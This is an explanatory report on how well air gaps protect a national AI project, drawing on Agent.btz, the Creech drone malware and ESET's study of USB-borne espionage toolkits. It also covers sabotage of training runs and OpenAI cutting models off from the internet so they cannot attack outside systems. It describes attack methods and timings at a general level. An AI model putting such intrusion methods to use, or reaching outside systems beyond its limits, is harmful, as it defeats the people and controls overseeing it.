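# How much protection isolation gives: the evidence from intrusions into air-gapped government networks

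## What is an air gap, and why would a national AI project want one?

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside, so that data crosses only when someone carries it. Armed forces keep their most sensitive computers behind air gaps, and Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* lists stock exchanges, insurers and biomedical manufacturers among the other users. The appeal is that a remote hacker has no connection to come in through. Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, who heads the Indian Air Force, said in November 2026, "Our networks are air-gapped, so people cannot do cyber attack on that." He saw insiders as the remaining threat.

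Air-gapped networks can still be breached. In 2008, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) called Agent.btz spread through classified US military networks from a single flash drive. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, spread on USB drives and targeted industrial equipment in Iran. By late 2021, the Slovak security company ESET (2021) had counted 17 toolkits, sets of malware components that work together to reach an isolated system and carry data or commands across the gap.

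Governments are installing commercial AI models on classified networks, and some advisers want a single state-led project to build the most capable models. If such a project cut itself off from the internet, it would be harder to attack remotely, but it would also lose security services delivered over the internet.

### Three arrangements under one name

The official US definition of an air gap is stricter than everyday usage. AKIT's *air gap (2)*, an entry in an Estonian dictionary of security terms, reproduces it from the US government's 2015 glossary for national security systems. Under this definition, the two systems have no physical connection, and any logical connection between them "is not automated", meaning that a person has to make and control the transfer. A logical connection here is any path by which data gets from one system to the other, including a disc carried by hand.

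Full physical isolation meets both conditions. Files go in and out only on removable media (USB drives, discs and external disks). Administrators often call the protected system the "high side" and the ordinary, connected one the "low side", terms that TechTarget's *air gapping* explains.

Isolation with controlled transfers keeps the network off the internet but adds a checked crossing point. This can be a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, a guard, or a human reviewer. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a guard as a gateway trusted to pass data between two systems with different security policies. According to NIST's definition of *logical perimeter*, "air gap" commonly refers to the place where human review happens, which makes the term ambiguous. In the strict sense, an air gap requires data to be transferred manually, so a network behind an automatic guard doesn't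 have one, however well the guard works.

A segmented network has no direct internet link, but an intruder can still reach it through other machines that do. For example, if an office computer receives email and can also log in to a protected server, whoever takes over that computer can use it to reach the server. Owners often wrongly call such networks air-gapped, and vendors encourage this. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?* lists an "operational" air gap as one recognised type, in which procedures and human oversight govern access through firewalls and VPNs (encrypted links that run over other networks). A network that anyone can reach through a firewall is still connected. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), by Mordechai Guri, who studies air-gap attacks at Ben-Gurion University, otherwise describes full isolation, but its phrase "physically or logically disconnecting" a computer could also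 cover a segmented network.

These distinctions determine what a breach can prove. If intruders entered a supposedly air-gapped network through a wired connection, the network was only segmented and its owner did not know it, so the breach provides little evidence about how well full isolation works.

### What still has to cross

Even an isolated computer system is useful only if software, data, hardware and repair staff can go in and results can come out. For example, a hypothetical government laboratory that trains AI models on a fully isolated network would still have people and material going in and out on an ordinary weekday.

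To update software behind an air gap, an administrator downloads the latest security fixes and a new version of a programming library on an internet-connected computer. She scans the files, copies them to a disc, carries it through a locked door and installs everything by hand. People tire of this chore, and then the software inside falls out of date. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas says outdated systems and poor employee habits still leave openings for attackers despite an air gap.

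A researcher in an air-gapped laboratory needs fresh text and computer code to train on. A colleague outside gathers the files, and somebody brings them in on an external disk. To train a model to use the web, the laboratory needs a copy of the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes how OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored and indexed pages when it stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training.

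At noon a lorry delivers replacement processors and network switches. Factories, shippers and resellers have all handled them, and the laboratory cannot inspect every chip. In mid-afternoon a cooling unit fails, and the manufacturer sends a technician with a diagnostic laptop that was on the internet the night before. Suppliers and technicians like these are a known weak point. Darktrace's *why the air gap is not enough* describes how Russian intruders got into supposedly air-gapped energy systems by first compromising suppliers who had legitimate access. Darktrace sells AI-based defences, so it benefits from arguing that air gaps are not enough, but the risk from suppliers exists regardless of what it sells.

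In the evening, a reviewer reads a research report, approves it and copies it to a disc so it can leave the isolated network. If another agency is to use the finished model, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) have to leave too. A careful reviewer can check a ten-page report line by line, but nobody can read through billions of numbers to see whether something else is hidden among them.

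Guri writes that attackers can get into an isolated network through removable media and other physical access, the software and hardware supply chain, configuration errors, and staff they have deceived. Even on an ordinary day, when nobody made a configuration error or fell for a trick, the laboratory received discs from outside, a visiting technician and hardware that many people had handled. How much an air gap protects a network therefore depends heavily on how much traffic across the gap the work requires, and AI development requires a lot.

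### Theft, sabotage and hidden presence

An intruder can do three kinds of harm, and an air gap does not hinder them equally.

Theft means copying data or model weights out of the network. Weights are an unusual target because whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it. A thief has to get into the network and then get the files out, a step called exfiltration. A data diode that points inwards helps because it lets updates in but doesn't let stolen files out through the same device.

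Sabotage means damaging the system or corrupting its work. An attacker who has decided beforehand what the malware should do needs only a way in, so an inward-pointing diode hinders theft but not sabotage. In an AI project the damage could be hard to recognise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes insiders who tamper with weights or training data, and hackers who subtly degrade a training run so that the finished model is disappointing. It points out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives the attacker cover. If a model scores a little below expectations, its engineers may not be able to tell whether it was sabotaged.

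A lasting hidden presence is an intruder who stays inside a network unnoticed, whether or not he has yet taken or broken anything. He learns how the network works and can still steal or do damage later. The key measure is dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an intruder who got in through an unauthorised miniature computer in April 2018 stayed hidden for about 10 months, entered two of the laboratory's three main networks and took roughly 500 megabytes, according to the Hindustan Times's account of the inspector general's findings. That network was not air-gapped, so the case shows that an internet connection does not guarantee quick discovery.

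### What an isolated network gives up

Much of today's security software uses cloud-connected AI defence, in which a small program on each computer works with AI models in a distant data centre. The program records which other programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact, and sends these records, called telemetry, to the software's maker or a monitoring centre. AI models there compare the telemetry with records from the maker's other customers. A file new to one ministry, for example, may have behaved suspiciously at a dozen companies the day before. If the models classify the file as malicious, the program blocks it or cuts the machine off from other computers on its network. The maker then updates every customer's software to recognise the attack.

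On a fully isolated network, telemetry cannot get out, verdicts cannot get back in, and updates must wait for an administrator to bring them in on disc. A diode pointing outwards would let the telemetry out, but no verdict could return through it, and it would give an intruder a way to send out stolen data. Telemetry is also sensitive because it is a continuous record of what a secret laboratory does on its computers.

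ESET explains that security companies depend on telemetry to find new threats. Isolated systems send none, which creates "a significant blind spot" and lengthens the time before anyone discovers malware on them. The blind spot also limits the evidence, because ESET's 17 toolkits are only the ones that somebody found, and such toolkits operate where finding them is hardest.

Isolation also makes it harder to get help after an intrusion. Darktrace points out that an outside investigation team may have trouble reaching the network at all. An isolated site can run AI models on its own computers to do the same work (on-site AI defence), but without the constant supply of other customers' records.

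### Who wants isolated AI, and who already runs it

The closest thing to an existing example is Venado, a supercomputer in New Mexico that was then the 19th-fastest in the world. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) moved it to a classified network and by August 2025 was running OpenAI's o3 model on it for national security research. NNSA (2025), the federal agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced the deployment as its own. The machine and the model both came from outside the classified network, so both had to cross its boundary. The laboratory's plan, published in January 2025, was for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia to share the machine. A protected network that serves three laboratories extends well beyond a single room, so its owners have to secure the links between sites as well as the boundary.

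The US military has acted on a larger scale. In 2026 the War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is for more tightly restricted data. Classification restricts who may see the data, but it doesn't determine which of the three arrangements protects the network.

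Such networks also take in new models fairly often. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic's models to other vendors' after a contract dispute. Emil Michael, the under secretary who gave the figure, wants several suppliers at once because the leading model changes from month to month. This is a sensible purchasing policy, but while it lasts, very large files that people can't read will keep crossing into classified systems.

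Vendors now sell isolation as a product. In June 2026 the software company Palantir offered US agencies a system that runs NVIDIA's openly available Nemotron models in air-gapped environments. Agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*. Adapting an existing model takes much less work than building a leading one from scratch behind an air gap.

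The usual model for that larger ambition is the Manhattan Project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a programme of that name for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues picture the result as a desert compound housing the country's AI chips and top researchers. They think it a bad idea because satellites would spot it, rivals would fear whatever it produced, and a large share of the necessary researchers would be Chinese nationals. A government that secluded a site to keep it secret would also have good reason to isolate its network. The policy institute RAND also discusses isolation in its report on securing model weights.

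*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate them, and that the expectation of sabotage will deter everyone from trying. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The escalation runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to missile strikes on data centres. According to the paper, hardening would give limited protection, because burying a data centre would multiply construction time by three to five, push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it exposed to insiders and hackers. The paper favours an agreement among states not to fortify such sites at all, like the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences.

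On this view, a very good air gap could be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which is far less stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security has to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's work. Whether isolation meets both requirements is an empirical question. An air gap that stopped criminals but only somewhat slowed states would preserve the deterrent, while one that stopped both would undermine it. A government that simply wants to protect its project will hope to stop both, but the strategists' worry about that outcome is not evidence that an air gap can achieve it.

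AI companies have a different motive for isolation. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would train its most advanced models without internet access, mainly to stop them from reaching and attacking outside systems, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams inside them, in Iowa or wherever they are. He doubted that the added safety would justify the burden for a company acting alone. The report also cites an OpenAI security engineer on the thousands of researchers who build, change and test training environments. A state project would face the same difficulties.

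A government can order its researchers to Iowa more easily than a company can, but isolation still slows its work. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial AI model at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. This is a single anonymous anecdote about an unclassified platform that only restricts what its users can do. Full isolation would restrict them more.

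A national project can estimate in advance how much an air gap will slow its work. It is much harder to judge whether the gap improves security overall, because the missing connection that keeps remote attackers out also cuts the project off from outside defences that rely on telemetry and might catch someone who gets in by another route.

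## What happened when Agent.btz infected US military networks in 2008?

In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government networks as well as spying on foreign ones, found a worm called Agent.btz on military networks that were supposed to be separate from the internet. It had come in on a USB drive. William Lynn, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, officially disclosed the breach two years later and called it the most significant that US military computers had ever suffered. Popular accounts of Agent.btz include many claims that nobody has established.

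A former serviceman recalls in TaoSecurity's *The Inside Scoop on DoD Thinking* (2010) that when he was in uniform, any compromise of a classified system was itself classified, so the public may never have heard of similar breaches. News of Agent.btz did leak. Reporters had identified the worm by November 2008, and Lynn's disclosure added few new details, according to Defense One's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010). The fullest public account came a year later in the Washington Post, where Nakashima's *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (2011) drew on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew about the operation.

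### How the worm worked

Agent.btz was not advanced software. It was a variant of SillyFDC, a worm about three years old that the security company Symantec had rated a "very low" risk in 2007, according to Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. It spread through autorun, a Windows feature that started a program on a USB drive as soon as someone plugged the drive in. An infected drive held a copy of the worm and an instruction telling Windows to run it, so the user did not have to open anything. The worm then copied itself to any other drive plugged into that computer, and each of those drives could infect the next machine. Switching autorun off would have stopped the worm from spreading this way.

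The worm could spread on its own but do little else. To steal documents, it needed a command channel through which an attacker could send it instructions. It sent short signals, called beacons, to a computer the attacker controlled, which was supposed to tell it which files to take and how to send them. It also tried to download an additional encrypted program, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Agent.btz* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques. This would all have worked over the internet on an ordinary office computer, but on an isolated network the beacons could not reach the attacker's computer. The worm could therefore infect a machine holding war plans without sending any of them out.

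### From an unclassified laptop to the top-secret network

The worm had been on the internet for months before the US military noticed it. In June 2008 it appeared on the military computers of a NATO government. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, analysed it there and named it Agent.btz, the next name in its sequence after Agent.bty.

In the official account, given by Lynn (2010) in the Foreign Affairs article *Defending a New Domain*, someone inserted an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm then got onto a network run by US Central Command, the headquarters for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and spread unnoticed on both unclassified and classified systems. Lynn said in a talk that September that the drive had been used to move data from unclassified networks to classified ones, a routine task on any isolated network (Council on Foreign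 Relations, *The Pentagon's New Cyberstrategy*, transcript).

The worm reached two classified networks. The first was SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, which the Defense and State departments use for classified material below the most sensitive level. It follows the same technical rules as the internet but is a separate network. The second was JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communication System, which carries top-secret information to US officials around the world. Nakashima does not explain how the worm also got onto JWICS, although another drive seems the likeliest route.

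These networks may not have been strictly air-gapped. Nakashima describes networks of this kind as physically separated from the internet, while Shachtman writes that SIPRNet and JWICS had "only the thinnest of connections" to it. The disagreement has little bearing on how the worm got in, since by every account it came on a drive, but it matters more for whether anything got out.

The worm was discovered when a young NSA analyst noticed its beacons. The analyst belonged to a small team that the NSA had employed since 2006 to hunt for suspicious activity on the government's secure networks. Beacons ought to stand out on a network with no internet access, since legitimate software there has little reason to keep contacting an internet address. The defenders were monitoring the network from the inside, needed no outside security company, and had the NSA's resources, but they still could not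 tell how long the worm had been there.

### Operation Buckshot Yankee

The analysts took a few days to decide that the breach was serious. On the afternoon of Friday 24 October, Richard Schaeffer, the NSA's top computer protection official, was in a briefing with President Bush when an aide handed him a note about it. By that evening the NSA had told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the deputy defence secretary and senior members of Congress.

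The team worked through the night on a way to answer the worm's requests for instructions with an order to shut down. On Saturday afternoon they loaded a server onto a truck, drove it to a nearby office of the agency that runs the military's long-distance networks, and tested the order there to make sure it would not disrupt software that commanders in the field relied on. The worm on the test server went dormant.

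That took about a day, and cleaning the real networks took far longer. Staff had to take infected computers offline one by one, clean them and reformat their hard drives. Another NSA unit, which normally breaks into foreign systems, searched outside the military's networks for new variants so that the defenders could prepare for them. The military's offensive cyber unit proposed disabling the worm on other people's computers, including some abroad. Senior officials refused because they regarded the worm as espionage and thought that espionage did not justify such an aggressive response.

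New infections tailed off in early 2009, but the clean-up, which the military named Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months of what Shachtman calls "stop and go effort". Some of the delay was unrelated to the worm. General Kevin Chilton, who headed US Strategic Command, which had a leading part in network defence, asked how many computers were on the network and how they were set up, and could not get an answer in over a month. GAO's *Defense Department Cyber Efforts* (2011) reports that his command also found confusion about who was in charge, because the infected network fell under both Strategic Command and a regional command. This is the public version of a classified report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The Defense Department had the classified details removed, so it documents the disorganised response but reveals little about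 the infection.

Chilton's trouble is a reason to be careful with the widely circulated figure of 300,000 infected computers. The figure is possible. Lynn put the military's computing devices at seven million, so 300,000 would be about 4% of them. *Flash media possible cause of Predator drone virus*, a staff notice from F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, also mentions "hundreds of thousands" of infected Defense Department computers. But a notice from one base is weak evidence for a total, and Nakashima, who had new information on the extent of the infection, gives none. Any such total would also combine ordinary office computers with those on the classified networks, SIPRNet and JWICS. The number of infected computers on the classified networks would help in judging an air gap, but it is not public.

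### Where the drive came from

No public evidence identifies the drive that started the infection, the person who inserted it or the base where it happened. Lynn writes as though the military knew which drive it was, but the investigators told Nakashima that they did not. They collected thousands of thumb drives, many of them infected, and spent months looking for "Patient Zero", the first one. "It turned out to be too complicated," one official said. Lynn may have known something that the investigators did not, or he may have simplified.

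The officials' best guess was carelessness. Afghanistan had the most infections, and a soldier, official or contractor there could have used a thumb drive on an infected computer in an internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine. One former official was fairly confident that somebody had gone "to a kiosk" and broken the rules. If so, a common worm could have reached the classified network without anyone targeting it.

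In another version, Russia planted the drives. Quartz's *A 2008 Russian hack on the US was way crazier* retells it from *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's 2016 history of cyber war. Russian agents noticed that US service members bought computer supplies at kiosks near NATO's headquarters in Kabul, so they supplied the shops with drives carrying malware. The kiosk in the first version was a place to use a computer, not a shop that sold drives. If investigators could not find the first drive, they could not have traced it to a shop, so Kaplan's version would need other evidence, such as intelligence about the Russian operation. That evidence may exist, but it is not public.

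A former airman, Henkel, gave Kaplan's version some support in October 2026. He described how pilots used to write data to a CD, take it to a classified system to finish planning the mission, and then carry it to the aircraft, where it helped with navigation and held threat information. When thumb drives became common, pilots switched to them without understanding that a drive could carry malware from one system to the other. Personnel in Afghanistan bought the drives in local markets, and Henkel himself would ask a vendor for 100 at a time. He was 22 and junior in rank, and says colonels and majors would not listen when he told them they were breaking the rules.

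Henkel also says that America's enemies noticed this habit and began supplying infected drives to the vendors. His account is good evidence of how his colleagues bought and used drives, because he saw it himself. He was in a much weaker position to know who supplied the market stalls, and by 2026 the same story had been in print for ten years in Kaplan's book, so he may have been repeating it.

Other evidence makes it believable, but does not prove, that someone planted an infected drive in Kabul in 2008. In 2006 journalists found US military USB drives with unencrypted classified files on sale in Afghan flea markets, as Information Security News recounted at the time, so drives were already moving between bases and local markets. In June 2026 Cluley reported in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* that Japan's army had used counterfeit infected drives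 for nearly a year after receiving them during earthquake relief in 2024, so supplying a military with infected drives can evidently work.

The parking lot is the least supported part of the story. We Are The Mighty's *The worst cyber attack in DoD history came from a USB drive* says the breach began in a parking lot at a US base in the Middle East. In the familiar version, a curious soldier picks up a drive that a spy dropped there. Lynn mentions a base and a laptop but no parking lot, and the officials Nakashima interviewed don't mention one either. Security testers commonly drop drives in parking lots, which may be how the detail got into the story.

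### Who wrote it

In November 2008 defence officials told the Los Angeles Times that the attack might have originated in Russia, but that they had not identified its source or motive and might never do so. Russia called the accusation "groundless" and "irresponsible". The officials also said that the software was "apparently designed specifically to target military networks". This is hard to reconcile with the same article, *Pentagon computer networks attacked*, which reported that the worm had been circulating on civilian computers in the United States for months, though it was not clear whether the version on the classified network was the same one.

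Lynn went further in 2010 and wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had placed the code on the drive. Some of the people who had cleaned up the worm doubted this. "The code was used by Russian hackers before. But who knows?" one officer told Shachtman, adding that months of forensic work had not settled the question. The doubters' main argument was that a spy agency seeking secrets from SIPRNet would hardly send a worm that Symantec rated a very low risk and that depended on an internet connection, which SIPRNet barely had, if it had one at all.

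Lynn agreed that the worm was not a very capable threat, but said that it "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" and argued that a breach by something so modest only showed how badly the Pentagon needed a new approach. This is a fair point about American defences, but it doesn't help to identify the worm's author. When asked at his talk in September whether the government knew which service it was, he said, "We did figure it out, yes," but would not name it. According to an auditors' letter in DefenceTalk's *Pentagon must improve, organize cyber efforts, says GAO*, he repeated in February 2011 that more than 100 foreign intelligence agencies had tried to breach the department's networks and that one had got into classified ones.

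The doubters' argument is weaker than it sounds. An intelligence service that infected the whole Central Command area would have had plenty to read on the unclassified networks, where the worm could contact its operators, and any infection of SIPRNet might have been incidental. Spies can also use simple tools, and a common worm helps them by looking like the work of criminals.

At the end of 2011, the officials who spoke to Nakashima still disagreed about where the malware came from and whether it was aimed at the US military. Former officials said there was evidence of a Russian role in developing it. Some doubted that the Russian spy service had created it to get into US military computers. They suggested that organised criminals might have been responsible, or that Russians might have worked on an early version that others later adapted. Other officials were certain that it was aimed at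 the Defense Department.

The US government took a firmer public position in December 2016, when the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security attributed Agent.btz to one or more Russian civilian and military intelligence services. This is some evidence of a Russian origin, but it does not identify the service responsible or establish that anyone meant the worm to reach SIPRNet. It is reasonable to treat a Russian origin as likely and a deliberate attack on the classified networks as unproven.

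### What the Pentagon changed

In November 2008 the Defense Department banned thumb drives and similar removable media worldwide, the most controversial order of the operation. Officers in Iraq and Afghanistan wore the drives on lanyards around their necks and used them to download combat imagery and share reports, often because they had no better way to move large files. The ban lasted until February 2010, when the military allowed limited use for essential missions.

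People still had to move files in the meantime. Under guidance from U.S. Air Forces Central, staff could use CDs, DVDs or floppy disks, and in some cases external hard drives, but they had to scan the discs for viruses first. Discs are somewhat safer than USB drives because a worm cannot copy itself onto a finished disc, but a disc can still carry an infected file. According to the notice at F. E. Warren, many people were still plugging in unauthorised devices, and a central monitoring office had begun to supply their names, along with the machines and times.

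The longer-lasting result was US Cyber Command, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered created in June 2009 to bring the military's scattered cyber units under one commander. It became fully operational in October 2010 with a staff of 750. The Pentagon had been considering such a merger before the worm appeared, so Agent.btz did not cause it, but General Keith Alexander, the NSA director who became the command's first head, called the episode "a great catalyst".

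Until 2008, Lynn said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". Under the new doctrine, defenders had to assume that some intruders would get past any boundary and hunt for them inside. The Pentagon also made security training and software updates mandatory and sped up the introduction of its Host-Based Security System, software that looks for threats on each computer. These are ordinary precautions, but trust in the air gap seems to have made them look less urgent on the networks that needed them most.

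### The drone crews at Creech

In September 2011 the Host-Based Security System detected malware on computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. The malware had infected both classified and unclassified machines. eWeek's *U.S. Strategic Drone Fleet Infected by Stealthy Keylogger Malware* quotes a source who complained to Wired that it "keeps coming back". Technicians removed it several times, but it returned, and they eventually had to erase the machines completely and set them up again.

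The Air Force played down the infection. In a statement reported in Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, it described the malware as a common program that steals login details, found on a stand-alone support network separate from the system pilots use to fly the aircraft. It also said that the malware could not transmit data or corrupt files, and that its tools detected this type as soon as it appeared. The claim of immediate detection is hard to reconcile with technicians having to wipe the same machines repeatedly, but nothing contradicts the claim that the flight controls were safe, and missions continued throughout.

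No one publicly established how the malware got in. Removable drives are the main suspected route because Creech was one of the few bases exempt from the limits on them. Its crews used drives to load map updates and move mission videos between computers, according to eWeek. Three years after removable drives had let in Agent.btz, the military had a rule against using them, but the drone crews could not work under it. An isolated site whose work depends on moving large files will face the same pressure for exemptions.

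### Did any secrets get out?

Lynn wrote that the worm had established a beachhead "from which data could be transferred to servers under foreign control". Some later accounts change "could be" to "was". The Associated Press (2010) noted at the time that he had not disclosed what secrets, if any, the intruders had taken. One officer in the clean-up told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had collected, whether any had got out, and who had received it. The officials who spoke to Nakashima said no evidence had emerged that the worm had contacted its master computer or put secret documents in enemy hands.

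The worm's design makes this believable, at least for the classified networks. It was still beaconing when the analysts found it, as a program does while waiting for instructions, although it might also have kept beaconing after receiving some. Theft would have been much easier on the unclassified networks, where infected computers had internet access.

Agent.btz could carry information out of an isolated network on USB drives. It wrote a file to every drive plugged into an infected computer, and according to MITRE ATT&CK this file held information about the computer and a log of the worm's activity. If somebody took such a drive from a SIPRNet machine to an ordinary one, the file went too. An attacker who managed to collect it there would have learned something about the classified machine, but this would have been far less useful than the documents on it. Later espionage toolkits used USB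 drives to carry stolen documents out.

The Agent.btz case shows that a simple worm could enter isolated military networks on a removable drive and spread through them for an unknown time, and that removing it could take more than a year. It does not show that anyone stole classified documents. If nobody did, the lack of an outside connection was much of the reason, because the worm had reached the right computers and mainly lacked a way to contact its operators. An attacker who planned for the air gap from the start would not have had that weakness.

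## How have espionage toolkits crossed air gaps on USB drives?

Other espionage groups solved the communication problem that limited Agent.btz by using the USB drive to communicate in both directions. The drive carries the attackers' programs in and stolen files out, usually without the employee who plugs it in at each end knowing. Most public knowledge of this method comes from ESET's study of 17 toolkits and a few cases made public since.

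### What the 17 toolkits had in common

For ESET's study, Alexis Dorais-Joncas and Facundo Muñoz compared findings published by more than ten organisations and checked some of the technical details themselves. Air-gap malware had no precise technical definition, so they defined it as malware, or a set of components working together, that gives an attacker a hidden offline way to communicate with an isolated computer. The communication could run in both directions or only out of the isolated computer.

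Under this definition, a toolkit qualifies based on its capabilities, even if researchers have never seen it cross a real air gap. Three of the 17 appear only in the Vault 7 leak of CIA documents, which describe them as operating between 2013 and 2016, and ESET has never found a copy in use. Agent.btz is also on the list, presumably because of the log file it left on every drive.

The classification of some toolkits as air-gap malware is open to argument. *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage*, from Cybersecurity Help, lists Ramsay among the toolkits of a group called DarkHotel, but Ramsay was doubted as soon as it became public. A reader commenting under Schneier (2020), *Ramsay Malware*, objected that a lack of network communication doesn't show that malware was made for air-gapped networks, and that any separate tool for getting the data out was not part of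 Ramsay's code. An anonymous comment is poor evidence about the malware itself, but the component that takes data off the isolated machine is also missing from a later and better documented case.

All 17 toolkits were built for espionage, and at least one could also carry out sabotage, as Stuxnet did. All of them attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to move data across the gap. ESET found no confirmed use of a covert channel such as radio leakage or sound.

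More than 75% of the toolkits (at least 13) used malicious shortcut files or autorun files, either to infect the first isolated computer or to spread from there. A shortcut, such as an icon on a Windows desktop, is a small file that opens something else when clicked. Over ten years, researchers discovered and Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws that let a malicious shortcut run an attacker's code, but isolated networks often get such fixes late.

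ESET attributes every toolkit to an advanced persistent threat, an organised and usually state-backed group that pursues its targets for a long time. Four of the toolkits emerged in the first half of 2020. SecurityWeek took this as proof of growing interest in isolated systems. It could also mean that researchers had become better at finding such tools, since several had been in use for many years before anyone exposed them.

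### Connected and offline toolkits

Most of the 17 toolkits are connected, meaning they need an infected computer on each side of the gap. The attackers first take over an internet-connected computer whose USB drives later reach the isolated network. Where ESET could tell how they did this, they had used the same methods as ordinary criminals, either emails with malicious attachments or links, or worms on USB drives. When somebody plugs in a drive, a component on the infected computer copies malicious code onto it. The attackers can run the whole operation from another country.

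An offline toolkit uses no internet-connected computer. An operator or collaborator at the site prepares the drive, runs the malware on the isolated computer and collects the stolen files afterwards. Offline toolkits are rarer, probably because placing a person inside a secure building is harder than sending an email, but they leave nothing on internet-connected computers for a security company to notice.

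With either type, the code on the drive still has to run on the isolated machine. Some toolkits exploit a Windows flaw to run it without the user's help. The best-known example is the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet used. Other toolkits trick the user into running the code with a decoy document, an infected software installer, or a tampered copy of a file already on the drive. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022), a set of conference slides on the study, also classes autorun, which Agent.btz used, as a trick.

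In the remaining method, someone with physical access deliberately runs a hidden program. This suits offline toolkits best, but connected ones can use it too. In one example from the slides, malware on a connected computer infects only drives that contain a particular marker, and someone must then start the malware by hand on the isolated target. The marker suggests that the attackers were waiting for a particular person's drive.

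Once inside an isolated network, some toolkits collect a fixed list of files and do not try to survive a restart, while others install themselves and spread from machine to machine. About half can only send information out, so the attackers cannot update them or give them new commands. Most of the rest accept only a few simple commands, such as copying files whose names match a pattern or running a program stored on the drive. Some toolkits carry program modules, commands and stolen data in a storage area on the drive that does not appear in the ordinary list of files.

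### One drive's round trip

The GoldenJackal group used a two-way toolkit against an embassy in 2019, and ESET later described it in enough detail to trace a single drive's path. A clerk there might, for example, use one USB drive to move documents between an internet-connected computer, which the attackers have already infected, and an isolated one.

An employee plugs a USB drive into an internet-connected computer to fetch a report. A worm copies itself onto the drive, along with a delivery program that ESET named GoldenDealer. The worm probably hides the folder she used last and takes its name and icon. When she plugs the drive into the isolated computer and double-clicks what looks like her folder, she installs GoldenDealer, which writes a description of that computer onto the drive, including its user accounts and software.

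On Tuesday she takes the drive back to the connected computer. The copy of the delivery program there picks up the description and sends it to the attackers' server, which replies with one or more programs for the isolated computer. The delivery program hides them on the drive.

On Wednesday the clerk plugs the drive back into the isolated computer. The delivery program is already running there, so this time it takes the new programs from the drive and runs them without the clerk clicking on anything. On Thursday the clerk removes the drive, which holds whatever those programs have written to it for the attackers.

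In this example the drive crosses the gap once a day, in alternate directions. If she made one crossing a week, every step would take a week:

| What the attackers get | One crossing a day | One crossing a week |
|---|---|---|
| Files from a one-way toolkit | 1 day after entry | 1 week after entry |
| First command runs | 2 days after entry | 2 weeks after entry |
| Result of the first command | 3 days after entry | 3 weeks after entry |
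| Each later command, with its result | 2 days | 2 weeks |

These are the best cases for the attackers. The delivery program contacts the server only every 30 minutes and loads a drive when somebody plugs one in. If the clerk removes her drive after two minutes on Tuesday, the server's reply will probably arrive too late to be loaded before Thursday, which adds another two crossings.

Ten commands that each depend on the previous result would take 20 days if the USB drive crosses the air gap daily, and 20 weeks if it crosses weekly. An intruder with a live connection could finish them in an afternoon. An air gap therefore makes it very slow to explore an unfamiliar network or fix a problem.

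An air gap slows simple theft much less than it slows work that needs two-way communication. Attackers can load many programs onto a USB drive at once, and a one-way toolkit preset to take certain kinds of file can deliver them on the drive's first trip out. The delay also matters less for stolen documents, since a diplomatic cable is still worth reading a week later. This may be why so many of the toolkits did without two-way communication.

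GoldenDealer also uses only drives that have been plugged into both a connected computer and an isolated one, which it identifies by leaving a different mark on the drive in each case. The toolkit would therefore fail at a site that uses separate drives for incoming and outgoing files, because no drive would make the return trip, although an infected incoming drive could still do damage.

### GoldenJackal

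GoldenJackal has been active since at least 2019 and spies on governments and diplomats in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, first described the group publicly in 2023. ESET could not attribute it to any country. One technical term in the malware is typical of two other groups, Turla and MoustachedBouncer. The term may mean that the developers speak Russian, but ESET gives this clue little weight.

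In May 2022, ESET found a set of tools at a national government organisation in an EU country but couldn't link them to any known group. It made the link when the attackers later used a tool that resembled one Kaspersky had described. ESET then searched back and found an earlier attack on a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus.

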